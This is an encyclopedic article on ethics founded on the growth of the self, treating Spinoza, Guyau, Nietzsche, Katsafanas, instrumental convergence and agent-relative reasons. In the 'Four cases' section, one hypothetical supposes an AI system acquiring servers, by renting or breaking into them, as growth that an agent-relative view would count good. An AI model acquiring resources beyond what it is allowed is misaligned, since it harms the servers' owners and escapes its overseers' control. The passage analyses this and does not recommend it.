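# Expansion of the self as a foundation for ethics

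## What does it mean to base ethics on the growth of the self?

Self-expansion ethics is the view that the growth of an agent's capability, resources or complexity is the basic good, and that moral principles follow from it. An agent is anything that acts toward goals, such as a person or, on some accounts, an animal, a company or a computer program. Capability, or power, is how much an agent can bring about, whatever its goals are. Resources are what it can draw on, such as money, energy or computing hardware, and complexity is the amount of organised structure within it.

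Thinkers have reached positions of this kind from very different starting points. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza began from the conatus, his word for each thing's striving to persevere in its being. In the nineteenth century, the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau began from the tendency of life to intensify and spread. In the 2020s, supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, appealed to physics and evolution. They do not form a school, and "self-expansion ethics" is only a label for what their positions have in common.

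### Four claims about growth

Someone who says that growth matters may mean any of four things, and most confusion about the subject comes from switching between these meanings.

She may mean that agents in fact seek to grow. This is a claim about behaviour, which a biologist or an economist could check by observation, and someone can accept it without thinking that anything is good or bad.

She may mean that growth is useful for very different goals, as money is useful to both a missionary and a poisoner. Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* uses the term "instrumental convergence" for a similar thesis, that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means.

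She may mean that growth is one good among several. The philosopher William Frankena drew up a well-known list of things worth having for their own sakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces. It includes "power and experiences of achievement" and "adventure and novelty", along with life, health and strength, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, and peace.

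Or she may mean that growth is the good from which all other goods follow. Only this claim makes growth a foundation and so counts as self-expansion ethics.

To keep the four apart one needs the distinction between final and instrumental value. A thing has final value, in the definition that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss, if it is valuable as an end, for its own sake. It has instrumental value if it is valuable as a means to something else. (Many writers say "intrinsic" where this definition has "final", though strictly a thing's intrinsic value is the value it has because of its internal properties alone.)

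The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* illustrates the difference between the two kinds of value with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He assigns a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. Her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability given that action, so giving the penicillin scores 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3. He assigns no utility to penicillin itself. Its value comes entirely from the probabilities, so if he came to believe that it causes pneumonia, it would lose that value, but he would want to save his sister just as much. Someone who thinks growth is merely useful values it as the man values penicillin, while someone who accepts self-expansion ethics assigns utilities ultimately on the basis of growth alone.

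The word "foundation" also has a fairly exact meaning here. Helping people in need may be good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs may be good because it brings them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a chain of explanations as having to end at something that is good in its own right and that explains the goodness of everything before it. Frankena's list allows different chains to end at different goods, such as pleasure or friendship. In self-expansion ethics every chain ends at growth, so its defender has to explain friendship, fair shares and the relief of pain as good only because they make someone's self grow.

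Two questions are enough to identify a writer's position. The first is whether growth would be good if nothing further came of it, and the second is whether anything else would be good if it added to nobody's growth. A writer who thinks growth is merely useful answers no to the first question. One who agrees with Frankena answers yes to both. A self-expansion ethicist answers yes to the first and no to the second.

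There is a wrinkle about power in particular. Capability is by definition an ability to bring about other things, so it can look like the purest case of a mere means, which nobody could sensibly value as an end. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that this is too quick. Her example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may value for its own sake, but only on condition that it is useful for cooking. If she is right, a thing can have final value partly because it is a means, and there is no contradiction in saying the same of power. (Whether power really is like the frying pan is a separate matter.)

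### The is–ought gap

The is–ought gap is the idea that no statement of fact alone entails what anyone ought to do. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised it in the eighteenth century, at the end of *Moral Distinctions Not Derived from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morals move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step.

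Even if every organism strives to grow, it does not follow that any organism ought to. That conclusion needs another premise, perhaps that organisms ought to do what they strive to do, and that premise already contains an "ought". Growth may still be good, but an argument for this from the behaviour of living things needs at least one premise about value, and a reader should look for where it comes in. A philosopher who simply asserts that growth is good is not making this inference, though she still owes readers some reason to believe her.

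G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that, for any purely descriptive definition of "good", one can still sensibly ask whether something that fits it is good. For example, one can ask, "This enlarged her powers, but was it good?" Philosophers disagree about whether Moore's argument works. Even if it does, it counts only against the claim that "good" means "growth-producing". One can reject that definition and still hold that growth is what makes things good. Similarly, a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for its own sake, can hold that an experience is good because it is pleasant without claiming that the two words are synonyms.

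### Three choices

The claim that growth of the self is the basic good becomes a theory only once its proponents decide what grows, whose growth counts and where a self ends.

Capability, resources and complexity are easy to confuse because they often rise together, but one can rise without the others. Someone who learns to read can do more without owning more. A ministry that adds departments becomes more complex and may get less done. Each of the three is also hard to measure.

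The question of whose growth counts turns on a distinction that Derek Parfit named and Thomas Nagel had drawn before him. A goal is agent-neutral if every agent is to promote it wherever it can, and agent-relative if each agent is to promote its own instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates it with a phone call. If I have reason to ring a friend because the call will make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and a stranger who would be just as pleased to hear from me would do as well. If I have reason to ring because the call will make *my friend* happy, the reason is agent-relative. Nagel wrote such reasons as general principles, and growth fits his form easily. For any person *p* and any event *A*:

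- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone grow, *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p* grow, *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The agent-neutral and agent-relative principles differ only in whether *p* appears in the "if" clause, but this matters a great deal in practice. Under the agent-neutral principle all agents share one aim, while under the agent-relative principle each agent has a different aim, and these aims can conflict even though everyone follows a rule with the same wording.

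People do confuse the two. In 2008 a blogger called Roko proposed a morality built from the things that nearly any agent would find useful, and suggested that a very large collection of agents would end up agreeing on what is right. In a comment thread where Marcello and others debated the proposal, a reader named Carl objected with the example of two agents, one that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants agents of its own kind to become more capable, and each would accept less capability in the world as a whole if that served its ends better. Roko replied that he had written ambiguously and had meant that each agent, considered in isolation, would arrive at the same notion of the right thing to do. The two agents would then agree on the agent-relative principle but still be opposed to each other.

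The self could be as narrow as the body or as broad as all of life, with the person (a mind with its memories, skills and plans) and the group (a family, a firm, a nation) in between. Where we draw the boundary can reverse our judgment of an act. A soldier who dies defending a city has lost everything if his self is his body, but he may have helped his self grow if it is the city.

This choice also affects the previous one. If every agent's self includes all living things, then "promote your own growth" and "promote growth in any living thing" require the same thing of every agent, and the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral principles largely disappears. This is useful to philosophers who want to derive concern for others from concern for oneself.

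### Egoism, perfectionism and the moral circle

Self-expansion ethics is most often confused with egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines psychological egoism as the claim that each person has one ultimate aim, her own welfare, and ethical egoism as the claim that an act is morally required if and only if, and because, it maximises the agent's self-interest. Both claims are about welfare, which seems different from growth. A contented pensioner may be doing well while her powers shrink, and a founder who works himself into misery may be growing fast. An egoist could reply that welfare consists in growth, which would make his view the same as agent-relative self-expansion ethics. The agent-neutral kind is not egoism on any reading, since it can require a person to give up her own growth for somebody else's greater growth.

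Perfectionism is a closer relative of self-expansion ethics. Perfectionist theories hold that the good life consists in developing certain capacities to a high degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) counts Spinoza as a perfectionist, along with Aristotle, Aquinas and Marx. Traditional perfectionists value the capacities that belong to human nature, while self-expansion ethics in its plain form counts any increase in what an agent, human or not, can do. Perfectionists also have to decide whose development matters. Hurka (2021) points out in *Perfectionism* that in some versions a person has just as basic a reason to promote other people's perfection as her own.

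Expanding the self differs from widening the circle of moral concern to include, say, foreigners or animals. Someone who widens her moral concern comes to care about more beings but still regards them as other beings, while someone with a widened self regards them as part of what she is. The two may behave alike for years. But a person can widen her concern whatever she believes to be good, whether pleasure, justice or something else. Someone who widens her self has changed her mind about where she ends, and if she also accepts self-expansion ethics, the good she pursues for all those beings is growth.

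### Four cases

Something grows when a student learns medicine, a firm doubles its capital, a tumour enlarges or an AI system acquires servers, but it is not always the same thing. These examples show how far the versions diverge.

| Case | Capability | Resources | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student learns medicine | Rises | Fall during the years of fees and lost wages; may rise later | Rises, if organised knowledge counts as structure |
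| Firm doubles its capital | Rises, unless prices have doubled too | Rise, with the same exception | May hardly change: a second identical factory adds little |
| Tumour grows | The tumour's rises; the patient's falls | The tumour's rise at the patient's expense | Unclear: many tumours lose the specialised structure of the tissue they came from |
| AI acquires servers | Rises | Rise | May hardly change, if the servers run identical copies |

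The student's training is good on nearly every version, wherever one draws the boundary of the self. The exception is a version that counts only resources and considers only the years of study. The versions differ on who has reason to help her. On an agent-relative version, her teacher has no reason to help unless teaching makes the teacher grow, and a rival for her place at medical school has good reason to take it from her. On an agent-neutral version, the teacher does have reason to help, and the strength that her future patients recover also counts in favour of the training.

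If groups can be selves, then on an agent-relative version the firm does well to double its capital, wherever the capital came from. If only persons can be selves, the doubling is good only to the extent that it enlarges the selves of its shareholders, workers or customers. On an agent-neutral version, whether the doubling is good depends on where the capital came from. New production adds to the total, while capital won by ruining a competitor of the same size may leave the total unchanged.

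Very few versions of the view count a tumour's growth as good. Anyone who reserves the word "agent" for things with goals can set the case aside, because a tumour has none. If the self is the patient's body or person, the tumour is a part of the patient that destroys the rest, and the patient declines as it spreads. The growth counts as good only if we treat a line of cells as a self, measure its growth by its resources or its power to spread, and make the goal agent-relative. Even then, the growth is good only relative to the tumour, and the patient has the same kind of reason to have a surgeon remove it. An agent-neutral version that counts cell lines as selves must subtract the patient's losses from the tumour's gains, and the tumour dies too if the patient does.

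Suppose an AI system acquires servers that let it do more. If the AI counts as an agent, an agent-relative version that measures growth by capability or resources makes acquiring the servers a good aim for the AI, whether it rents them or breaks into them. This gives the servers' owner no reason to hand them over. An agent-neutral version must also account for what the previous users can no longer do without the servers. If the self is a company together with its tools, the servers are growth for the company as long as it can direct what the AI does with them. If the self is all life, the AI's own growth doesn't count because the AI isn't alive, and the servers are good to the extent that they let living things do more.

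## How did Spinoza and Guyau derive ethics from the striving to live and grow?

Spinoza set out his *Ethics* (1677) like a geometry textbook, in definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. Each proposition is followed by a demonstration and sometimes by a scholium, a remark in freer prose. Scholars cite the book in shorthand: 3p6 is the sixth proposition of Part 3, 3p11s is the scholium to 3p11, and 4d8 is the eighth definition of Part 4. As Hübner explains in *Spinoza's unorthodox metaphysics of the will*, Spinoza meant to deduce his moral doctrines from an account of what exists, without any distinctively moral premises. Two centuries later Guyau attempted something similar, starting from biology instead of metaphysics, and both had to get from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be.

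### From persevering to growing

Spinoza starts from the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing (3p4). A thing's definition states what it needs to exist, so he thinks a thing whose own essence was enough to destroy it would be a contradiction, like a square circle. He argues that suicide, an apparent counterexample, happens when causes outside a person's nature defeat them (4p20s).

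Spinoza next argues that everything strives to stay in existence as far as its own power allows (3p6). He calls this striving conatus. A thing could contain nothing self-destructive and still not strive, so he draws on Part 1 to explain the striving. There he argued that there is only one substance, which he calls God or nature, that its essence is power, and that particular things are finite ways in which this power acts. A stone or a person is therefore a small portion of power that opposes whatever would end it. Spinoza adds that this striving is the thing's actual essence (3p7).

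Several scholars take self-preservation to be a goal that things have, as the word "strives" suggests. Hübner disagrees, pointing out that Descartes used much the same words in his physics for a body's tendency to continue in its present state. She reads striving as a thing's essence producing effects, and perseverance as a feature that all those effects share, since no essence can produce its own negation.

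Spinoza then turns to minds. Desire is a person's striving together with her consciousness of it (3p9s). Whatever increases the body's power of acting also increases the mind's power of thinking (3p11). Joy is the passion by which the mind passes to a greater perfection, and sadness the passion by which it passes to a lesser one (3p11s). He first introduces a striving to gain power in 3p12, where the mind strives, as far as it can, to imagine things that increase the body's power of acting. His demonstration relies on 3p6, which is about striving to persevere, so here he moves from persevering to increasing one's power. By the demonstration of 4p8 he treats the two as equivalent, and passes from what helps to preserve our being to what increases our power with only a "that is" and a reference to 3p7.

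In *Conatus and Perfection in Spinoza*, Carriero asks how a tendency to improve fits with Spinoza's doctrine, which mentions only persevering. A comparison with physics shows the problem, since a body that keeps moving at a constant speed has no tendency to speed up.

One way to fill the gap is to use the only axiom of Part 4, that for any thing in nature there is a stronger one that can destroy it. More power then means a better chance of lasting, so a thing that strives to persevere will favour whatever strengthens it. The argument is reasonable, but it makes growth a means to survival, so someone whom nothing threatened would have no reason to grow.

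The alternative is to rely on 3p7. If a thing's striving, power and essence are one and the same, then, as Moauro (2025) notes in *Desire in Spinoza's Value Epistemology*, an increase in power is an increase in the thing's essence, reality or perfection. Growth would then need no further purpose. But the identity shows only that a thing with more power perseveres more strongly, not that a thing strives for more power than it has. Hübner argues, against the most common reading, that the conatus doctrine applies to God too. Nothing outside God can resist him, and nothing could add to a power that is already infinite. If she is right, God strives but cannot grow, so striving as such does not include striving for more. Spinoza has therefore probably justified growth only as a means, for finite things under threat.

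Spinoza also limits what counts as growth. In the preface to Part 4 of the Ethics, he remarks that a horse is destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect. A thing grows only when the power belonging to its own nature increases, so he would not count it as growth if a person became something else, however powerful.

In Part 4, Spinoza defines good as what we certainly know to be useful to us (4d1). He equates virtue with power, meaning a person's power to bring about effects that his own nature alone explains (4d8). So the more a person strives and is able to preserve his being, the more virtue he has (4p20). Viljanen, in *On the Derivation and Meaning of Spinoza's Conatus Doctrine*, describes Spinoza as equating virtue and active understanding with unhindered striving. Power in this sense is narrower than ordinary capability. A courtier whose craving for honour drives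 him to command thousands brings about a great deal, but things outside him explain much of what he does, and to that extent Spinoza counts him as passive.

Spinoza introduces value through these definitions. Nothing in Part 3 requires anyone to call power "virtue", and Hübner observes that Spinoza regularly gives traditional moral words new meanings. A reader could accept every proposition about striving and still ask whether she ought to become more powerful. Spinoza could answer that she can't ask this independently of her striving, because whatever she wants, she wants as a thing that strives to persevere. That answer depends on the claim that all her wants are ultimately directed at her own power.

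### From one's own power to other people's good

People ruled by passions come into conflict. In Spinoza's example, Paul hates Peter because Peter alone possesses something that Paul loves too (4p34). People always agree in nature only insofar as they live by reason (4p35). Since whatever agrees with our nature is good for us (4p31), nothing is more useful to a person than someone else who lives by reason (4p35, first corollary). Uniting also increases people's power, because two individuals of the same nature together make up one that is twice as powerful as either (4p18s). Reason seeks understanding (4p26), and the greatest good of those who seek virtue is common to all and can be enjoyed equally by all (4p36). So everyone who seeks virtue desires for others the good he wants for himself (4p37).

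Part of this argument is that I gain from having reasonable neighbours, so I have reason to help them become reasonable. The rest depends on the fact that understanding does not run out when people share it. If I teach you geometry, I know as much as I did before, and now you can correct my proofs. Each of us follows an agent-relative principle, but we end up with the same aim because understanding is a good that everybody can have at once.

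Land, public office and reputation cannot be shared in the way understanding can. Spinoza recognizes this in his example of Peter and Paul, and he blames the resulting conflict on the passions. But two reasonable farmers may need the same well in a drought, when it has enough water for only one. Spinoza could reply that water matters to them only as a means to a life of understanding, but only one of them would be able to live that life.

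Agreement in nature also determines who benefits. Spinoza thinks animals do not share our nature and that we may therefore use them as we please (4p37s1). Humans, too, may be less useful to each other when one party is far stronger than the other.

### Was Spinoza an egoist?

C. D. Broad described Spinoza as a psychological egoist in 1930, and Jonathan Bennett, Don Garrett and Steven Nadler have since agreed. Nadler calls Spinoza's egoism "unadulterated and exceptionless". The argument for this reading is that every desire is a form of striving, and people always strive for their own preservation and power.

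Steinberg (2025), in *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism*, argues that this conflates two claims and that Spinoza held neither. The first is that a person wants only her own welfare for its own sake. Steinberg cites as evidence against it the early *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*, where Spinoza describes people who pursue wealth or honour as ends in themselves. Spinoza thinks they are mistaken, but he doesn't think they secretly want something else.

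The second claim is that a person may want many things as ends in themselves, but always for her own benefit. Steinberg's main evidence against it is 3p59s, where Spinoza divides rational desires into tenacity, the desire to preserve oneself, and nobility, the desire to help other people and join them in friendship. This division would serve no purpose if every desire aimed at one's own benefit. Spinoza also allows for unselfish desires among the passions. Pitying someone who is suffering makes us sad, and a pure egoist could end that sadness by walking away, but Spinoza says that pity often makes us want to help.

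Steinberg replies to the argument from striving that a desire is striving shaped by a particular joy or sadness, as when the joyful thought of coffee becomes a desire for coffee. The desire originates in my striving, but this doesn't make my survival its object. Inferring that it does would be like inferring that Beethoven's symphonies must be disorderly because he wrote them in a messy flat. Michael LeBuffe had proposed a halfway position, on which people consciously pursue joy and whatever they associate with it. Steinberg thinks that joy is part of how we imagine the thing we want, not part of what we want.

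This is a convincing account of motives, but it leaves open why a reasonable person should cultivate nobility, a question Steinberg deliberately sets aside. Spinoza's first answer, in 4p35, is that other reasonable people are useful to such a person. Someone can consistently help a friend for the friend's sake while believing that friendship is worth having because it adds to one's own power. Spinoza's ethics seems to combine generous motives with an agent-relative foundation in this way.

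Spinoza's argument against treachery in 4p72s fits badly with a foundation in self-preservation. He considers whether a man might save his own life by treachery, and answers that if reason advised this to one man, it would advise it to everyone, and people would then have no common laws. But a man about to die might reply that he no longer has any use for common laws. Either Spinoza has brought in a demand for universality that self-preservation can't justify, or by "persevering in one's being" he means continuing to be reasonable, not merely continuing to live.

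### Does power make things good, or does desire?

The case for calling Spinoza a perfectionist rests largely on the preface to Part 4 of the *Ethics*, where he ranks people by how close they come to a model of human nature and explains greater perfection as greater power of acting. On what Moauro calls the objectivist interpretation, a thing is good if it increases our power, regardless of what we want. But in 3p9s Spinoza writes that we judge things good because we desire them, rather than desiring them because we judge them good. If he means that desire makes things good, then growth is not the foundation of his ethics.

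Defenders of the objectivist interpretation, such as Nadler and Andrew Youpa, answer that 3p9s describes our judgments of value, not value itself. They hold that gains in power bring joy and desire, which are therefore evidence of something good. Moauro argues that this reading cannot account for the text, because Spinoza holds that every value judgment depends on a desire and that no desire depends on a value judgment.

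We could infer a thing's goodness from our desire for it only if we already believed that desire is a reliable sign of goodness. Not everyone believes this, and Spinoza himself says that superstitious people take the good to be what brings sadness. He also holds that we acquire the notions of good and evil by feeling joy and sadness, so nobody could have had a belief about goodness beforehand. If joy itself instead presented a gain in power as good, it would contain a judgment of value, because for Spinoza having an idea of something already involves affirming it. But joy also determines what we desire, so a judgment of value would then produce a desire, which Spinoza rules out in 3p9s.

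Moauro acknowledges that this argument removes one defence of the objectivist interpretation but does not refute it, because in Part 4 Spinoza appears to say that some of what we desire is not good. Martin Lin, more drastically, holds that 3p9s misrepresents what Spinoza thought. The dispute affects how we judge Spinoza's greedy man, who thinks an abundance of money is best. If desire makes things good, money is good for him as long as he craves it, but if power does, he is wrong whenever the money leaves him weaker. Self-expansion ethics requires the second view. That view also fits better with Spinoza's advice to bring the passions under the control of reason, but 3p9s makes it hard to simply attribute the view to him.

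### Guyau on life that has to spend itself

According to Ansell-Pearson's *Morality and the philosophy of life in Guyau and Bergson* (2014), admirers in the 1880s regarded Guyau as the Spinoza of France. Like Spinoza, Guyau held that all desire is rooted in a tendency to continue existing. But he treats growth as part of what life is, so he doesn't need an argument, as Spinoza does, to get from persevering to growing.

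In his main work on ethics, *Outline of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction* (1885; an older translation calls it *A Sketch of Morality*), Guyau asks how much of morality would remain without absolute commands, reward or punishment. He looks for the answer in the facts of life, mostly unconscious life, since he thinks that instinct and habit drive most of what people do. But reflecting on an instinct tends to dissolve it, and a man who comes to see his kindness as an inherited habit may find it easier to drop. Guyau therefore wants a principle that grows stronger when people become conscious of it, and he proposes the most intensive and extensive life possible, in both body and mind. Ansell-Pearson (2015) explains in *Beyond Obligation?* that a more intensive life is one with a wider range of activity of every kind. Life is extensive insofar as it spreads to others, and Guyau held that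 it spreads almost in proportion to its intensity.

In Guyau's view, living beings accumulate strength and use it because they have it. Pleasure accompanies this activity but does not cause it. He is arguing against Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, whom he pictures as a financier entering profits and losses in an account book.

The spending is what turns this into an ethics. Life takes in and gives out, and the more it takes in, the more it needs to give out. In the body this means nutrition followed by reproduction, and Guyau insists that having offspring is a need of the parent. He believes that the mind works in the same way. People have more thoughts, more sympathy and even more tears than they need for their own preservation, and the surplus presses to get out. He calls this moral fecundity. It lets him join egoism and altruism, "to a certain measure" as he puts it, because the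 giver's own life requires the giving. The utilitarians began with my interest and yours and had to find a way from one to the other. On Guyau's view a purely selfish person has mutilated himself. (He did not recommend giving without limit, and warned against a kind of debauchery in which people live so much for others that they neglect themselves.)

### Why greater power brings greater duty

Guyau explains duty without absolute commands, as a pressure that people feel from their own powers. His central thought, quoted by the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin, is that to feel inwardly the greatest thing one is capable of doing is already to begin to know one's duty. Guyau finds a similar pressure in thought, since someone who conceives of a better course of action and doesn't take it is at odds with himself. He finds another in feeling, since people can increasingly enjoy their higher pleasures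 only in company.

Greater power therefore brings greater duty, almost by definition. Guyau writes that the superior being is the one who undertakes and risks the most, and that his greater store of strength both enables him to do this and gives him a greater obligation. Philosophers often say that if a person ought to do something, then he can do it. Guyau reverses this, holding that the ability to do something creates the obligation to do it.

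Guyau is partly right to connect duty with ability. A strong swimmer has a duty to a drowning child that a non-swimmer on the same beach does not have. But most people would say that the duty comes from the child's danger, and that the swimmer's strength only determines who has it. In Guyau's account the duty comes from the strength alone, yet the swimmer is just as strong when there is no one to save. A gifted forger also feels an urge to use his abilities, but he has no duty to forge. Guyau may have explained why duty feels like a force, but that force doesn't determine which acts are duties.

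Self-sacrifice looks like the hardest case for an ethics of growth, and Guyau addresses it. Much of what people call sacrifice is really risk, and he thinks people enjoy risk, in ideas as well as in action, because it makes them feel their strength. Kropotkin (1924), in *Ethics*, adds that the person who runs the risk usually hopes to win. Even when death is certain, Guyau says, a person can concentrate a whole life in one moment of love and sacrifice, and that moment may be worth more to her than years of ordinary existence. Dying can therefore express a person's own strength. Spinoza could not have agreed, because he held that nobody neglects to preserve his being unless external causes have defeated him.

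Guyau's claim requires intensity to make up for duration, but he doesn't say how much intensity is worth how much duration. The claim is easier to accept if part of a person's life continues in the people she saves. Otherwise, her death ends all the activity that his principle required her to enlarge. The intensity of the moment also has little to do with the worth of the cause, since a man who dies while massacring villagers may feel as exalted as one who dies defending them.

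### Why generosity and not conquest?

Guyau's ethics depends on his having a reason to expect that people will put surplus strength into work such as teaching or nursing rather than into invading their neighbours. He concedes that the struggle for life "is nowhere resolved" in nature and that morality can at best hope to resolve or reduce it. He also refuses to appeal to a law above life. The only rule he allows is that a larger and more complete life should regulate a smaller and less complete one. A conqueror would accept this rule, since he believes that his own life is the larger one.

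Guyau's main argument against the conqueror appeals to life's fecundity, which leads it to spread to others and give itself to them. But life can spread without giving, as an empire does when it plants colonies. Guyau's law that life gives out more as it takes in more also leaves open where it takes things from. He compares intelligence to a flame, which nobody can shut up and which survives only by passing itself on. The comparison suits intelligence because someone who passes on an idea still has it, but an actual flame spreads by burning what it touches. Guyau's argument works, like Spinoza's, for goods that people can share without losing them. He has no similar argument about food or territory.

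Guyau also argues that human pleasures are becoming more social, so that even eating and drinking have their full charm only in company, and that selfishness is gradually receding. This counts against a solitary tyrant, but not against a band of raiders who share their plunder and enjoy the feast together.

Kropotkin partly recognizes the problem, granting to Guyau's critics that acts of surplus will often go against the interests of society. He answers that people also strive for sociality, a life in harmony with society as a whole, and that this striving is at least as strong as the antisocial tendencies. He finds self-sacrifice for the family or group throughout the social animals. He regrets that Guyau gave the social instinct too little weight and overlooked how a growing idea of justice, meaning equity among human beings, settles cases of moral doubt.

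This is better psychology than Guyau's, but it undermines his foundation for ethics. If surplus strength becomes generous only when a separate social instinct directs it, then the goodness of generosity does not come from the growth of life. And if the two tendencies are equally strong, we need another basis for choosing between them. Kropotkin proposes justice, which he doesn't derive from growth.

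Ansell-Pearson's criticism, which he draws from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, also applies to the social instinct. In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), Bergson distinguished closed morality from open morality. Closed morality consists of the habits that hold a particular society together. It has the force of an instinct, and it ties people to their own group partly by setting them against others. Bergson thought the instincts behind social discipline were originally directed towards war. He took the praise given to murder, pillage and cheating in wartime as evidence that civilisation had changed these instincts little. Open morality is love of humanity, and Bergson denied that people arrive at it by gradually widening their love of family and country, since even a large nation is still a closed group. He thought they reach it by a leap, usually because an exceptional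 person, such as a saint or a prophet, has inspired them to follow.

If this is right, sociability can't do what Guyau and Kropotkin expect it to do. The raiders at their feast are fully sociable, and their fellow feeling makes them more dangerous to the next village. Ansell-Pearson concludes that Guyau was naive about moral progress because he did not account for closed morality. Bergson's examples do not show that sympathy can never widen gradually, and other philosophers have held that it does. But Guyau's argument requires intense life to become generous by its own nature, so the objection holds as long as intense and sociable life can also lead to war.

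In his 2015 paper, Ansell-Pearson adds a worry that Nietzsche seems to have had when he read Guyau's book, that Guyau attributes to nature the ideal he hopes to derive from it. Living things feed their young, but they also prey on one another and live as parasites. Guyau treats feeding the young as the essence of life and the rest as a conflict for morality to reduce. A biologist could record all of these facts without ranking them, so Guyau's description of life already contains a value judgment.

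## Does acting at all commit an agent to seeking more power?

Guyau's contemporary Friedrich Nietzsche also denied that living things mainly try to survive. In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he says physiologists should think twice before treating self-preservation as an organism's basic drive. He argues that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that its survival is only a frequent, indirect result. He calls this tendency the will to power. In section 349 of *The Gay Science*, added in 1887, he treats the wish to preserve oneself as a symptom of distress. He thinks life's more basic instinct is to expand its power, and that living things often risk or even sacrifice themselves to do so. He suggests that Spinoza's tuberculosis led him to emphasize self-preservation.

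In section 2 of *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Nietzsche defines good as everything that heightens a person's feeling of power, will to power and power itself, and bad as everything that comes from weakness. He defines happiness as the feeling that one's power is growing and that one is overcoming a resistance. Unlike Guyau, he doesn't expect the strong to be generous. In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he writes that the members of a healthy aristocracy may refrain from injuring each other, but that the group will still try to grow, seize and dominate, "not from any morality or immorality but because it is living".

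Nietzsche's most sweeping claims, such as that the whole world is will to power and nothing besides, come from notebooks he did not publish. His sister published a selection from them after his death as *The Will to Power*. The idea that living things actively look for resistance is also clearest in the notebooks, where he writes that people continually need displeasure rather than avoid it, because their will to power requires opposition. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, advises caution with this material. He doubts that Nietzsche thought every action aims at power, and takes power to be one of several values that Nietzsche believed Judeo-Christian morality had wrongly denigrated.

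Nietzsche may also have exaggerated his distance from Spinoza. Hannah Grosse Wiesmann (2015, *Acta Universitatis Carolinae Interpretationes*) argues that he meant the will to power as the antithesis of the conatus, but that it continues Spinoza's dynamic conception of power. Mills (2025), in *The Dehumanization of Nature and the Naturalization of the Human*, describes both the conatus and the will to power as a power that can increase while holding an individual together. But Nietzsche starts with growth, whereas Spinoza has to derive it from perseverance.

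### The argument from drives

In *The Affirmation of Life* (2006), Bernard Reginster reads the will to power as a will to encounter and overcome resistance, rather than to rule over other people, as the word "power" suggests. It can't be a person's only desire, since she must be pursuing something else before anything can resist her. A crossword enthusiast wants to finish the puzzle, but she also wants it to be hard. Once she has finished it, nothing resists her any more, so she needs another puzzle.

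In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, Katsafanas (2013) built an ethical theory on this conception of power, and he cares more about whether the theory is true than about whether Nietzsche held it. The theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that facts about what we have reason to do rest on facts about what makes something an action or an agent. Its central notion is the constitutive aim. Katsafanas says that a type of event *A* constitutively aims at a goal *G* if and only if every instance of *A* aims at *G*, and aiming at *G* is part of what makes an event an instance of *A*. For example, chess players aim at checkmate, and someone who pushes the pieces around without that aim isn't playing chess.

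Other constitutivists had proposed other aims for action. Korsgaard's is self-constitution, by which an agent makes herself into a unified whole, and David Velleman's is knowing what one is doing. Katsafanas proposes two. One is "agential activity", which an agent achieves if she approves of what she is doing and would still approve if she knew more about her motives. The other is power, in the sense of encountering and overcoming resistance. His argument for power goes roughly as follows:

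1. A drive aims at its own expression, and the objects that people pursue because of it are only occasions for expressing it.
2. Actions that stem from drives therefore aim at encountering and overcoming resistance.
3. All human actions stem from drives.
4. So encountering and overcoming resistance is a constitutive aim of human action.
5. If an action aims at something, that thing is a standard of success for the action.
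6. So overcoming resistance is a standard of success for every human action, and everyone who acts has some reason to meet it.

Katsafanas distinguishes drives from ordinary desires. My desire to watch a particular football match ends once I have watched it. A drive is a lasting disposition that affects how things appear, as hunger makes food look appealing, and it returns after each satisfaction. Its objects are also interchangeable, so someone with a drive to compete may do so at tennis, at work or over who tells the best story. Because she wants to compete, and not just to have won, she needs something to work against. If her opponent concedes before the first serve, she wins but her drive is not satisfied.

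As evidence, Katsafanas cites psychological research showing that people find challenges most satisfying when they are neither too easy nor beyond their abilities. He also draws on Nietzsche's view that creative people care more about creating than about the finished work. This evidence makes it plausible that some activities work as he describes, but his argument requires that all of them do.

### From aims to reasons

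Katsafanas tries to cross the is–ought gap by deriving standards for action from the aim of action. If a chess player gives away her queen and this makes winning less likely, her move was bad because she is trying to win. This judgment needs no further premise about the value of queens. A person can give up chess, so its standards bind only those who want to play, but nobody can give up acting and still go on deciding what to do. So if all action aims at power, the standard of power applies to everyone, whatever else they want.

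On this view, power has no value independent of human activity. We commit ourselves to valuing it just by acting. But Silk, in his review of *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, points out that this explains why we must regard power as valuable without yet showing that our commitment makes it valuable. Even if we had to believe something in order to act, we might still be wrong about it.

The philosopher David Enoch thinks that the move from "You inescapably do this" to "You should do this" is "not even the tiniest little bit" better than the move from "You actually do this". Katsafanas replies that he is not making that inference, because he starts from what people inescapably aim at, and aims supply reasons. Huddleston answers that having an aim is just as much a matter of fact as doing something. He imagines economists who spray a potion into the atmosphere that makes everyone try to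 maximise the satisfaction of their own preferences in all they do. If everyone's strongest reasons would then come from the potion, reasons depend on whatever aims people happen to have, which is the kind of view that Katsafanas hoped to improve on. If Katsafanas says that maximising preference satisfaction is not the real aim of action, he seems to be relying on a prior idea of what people *should* aim at.

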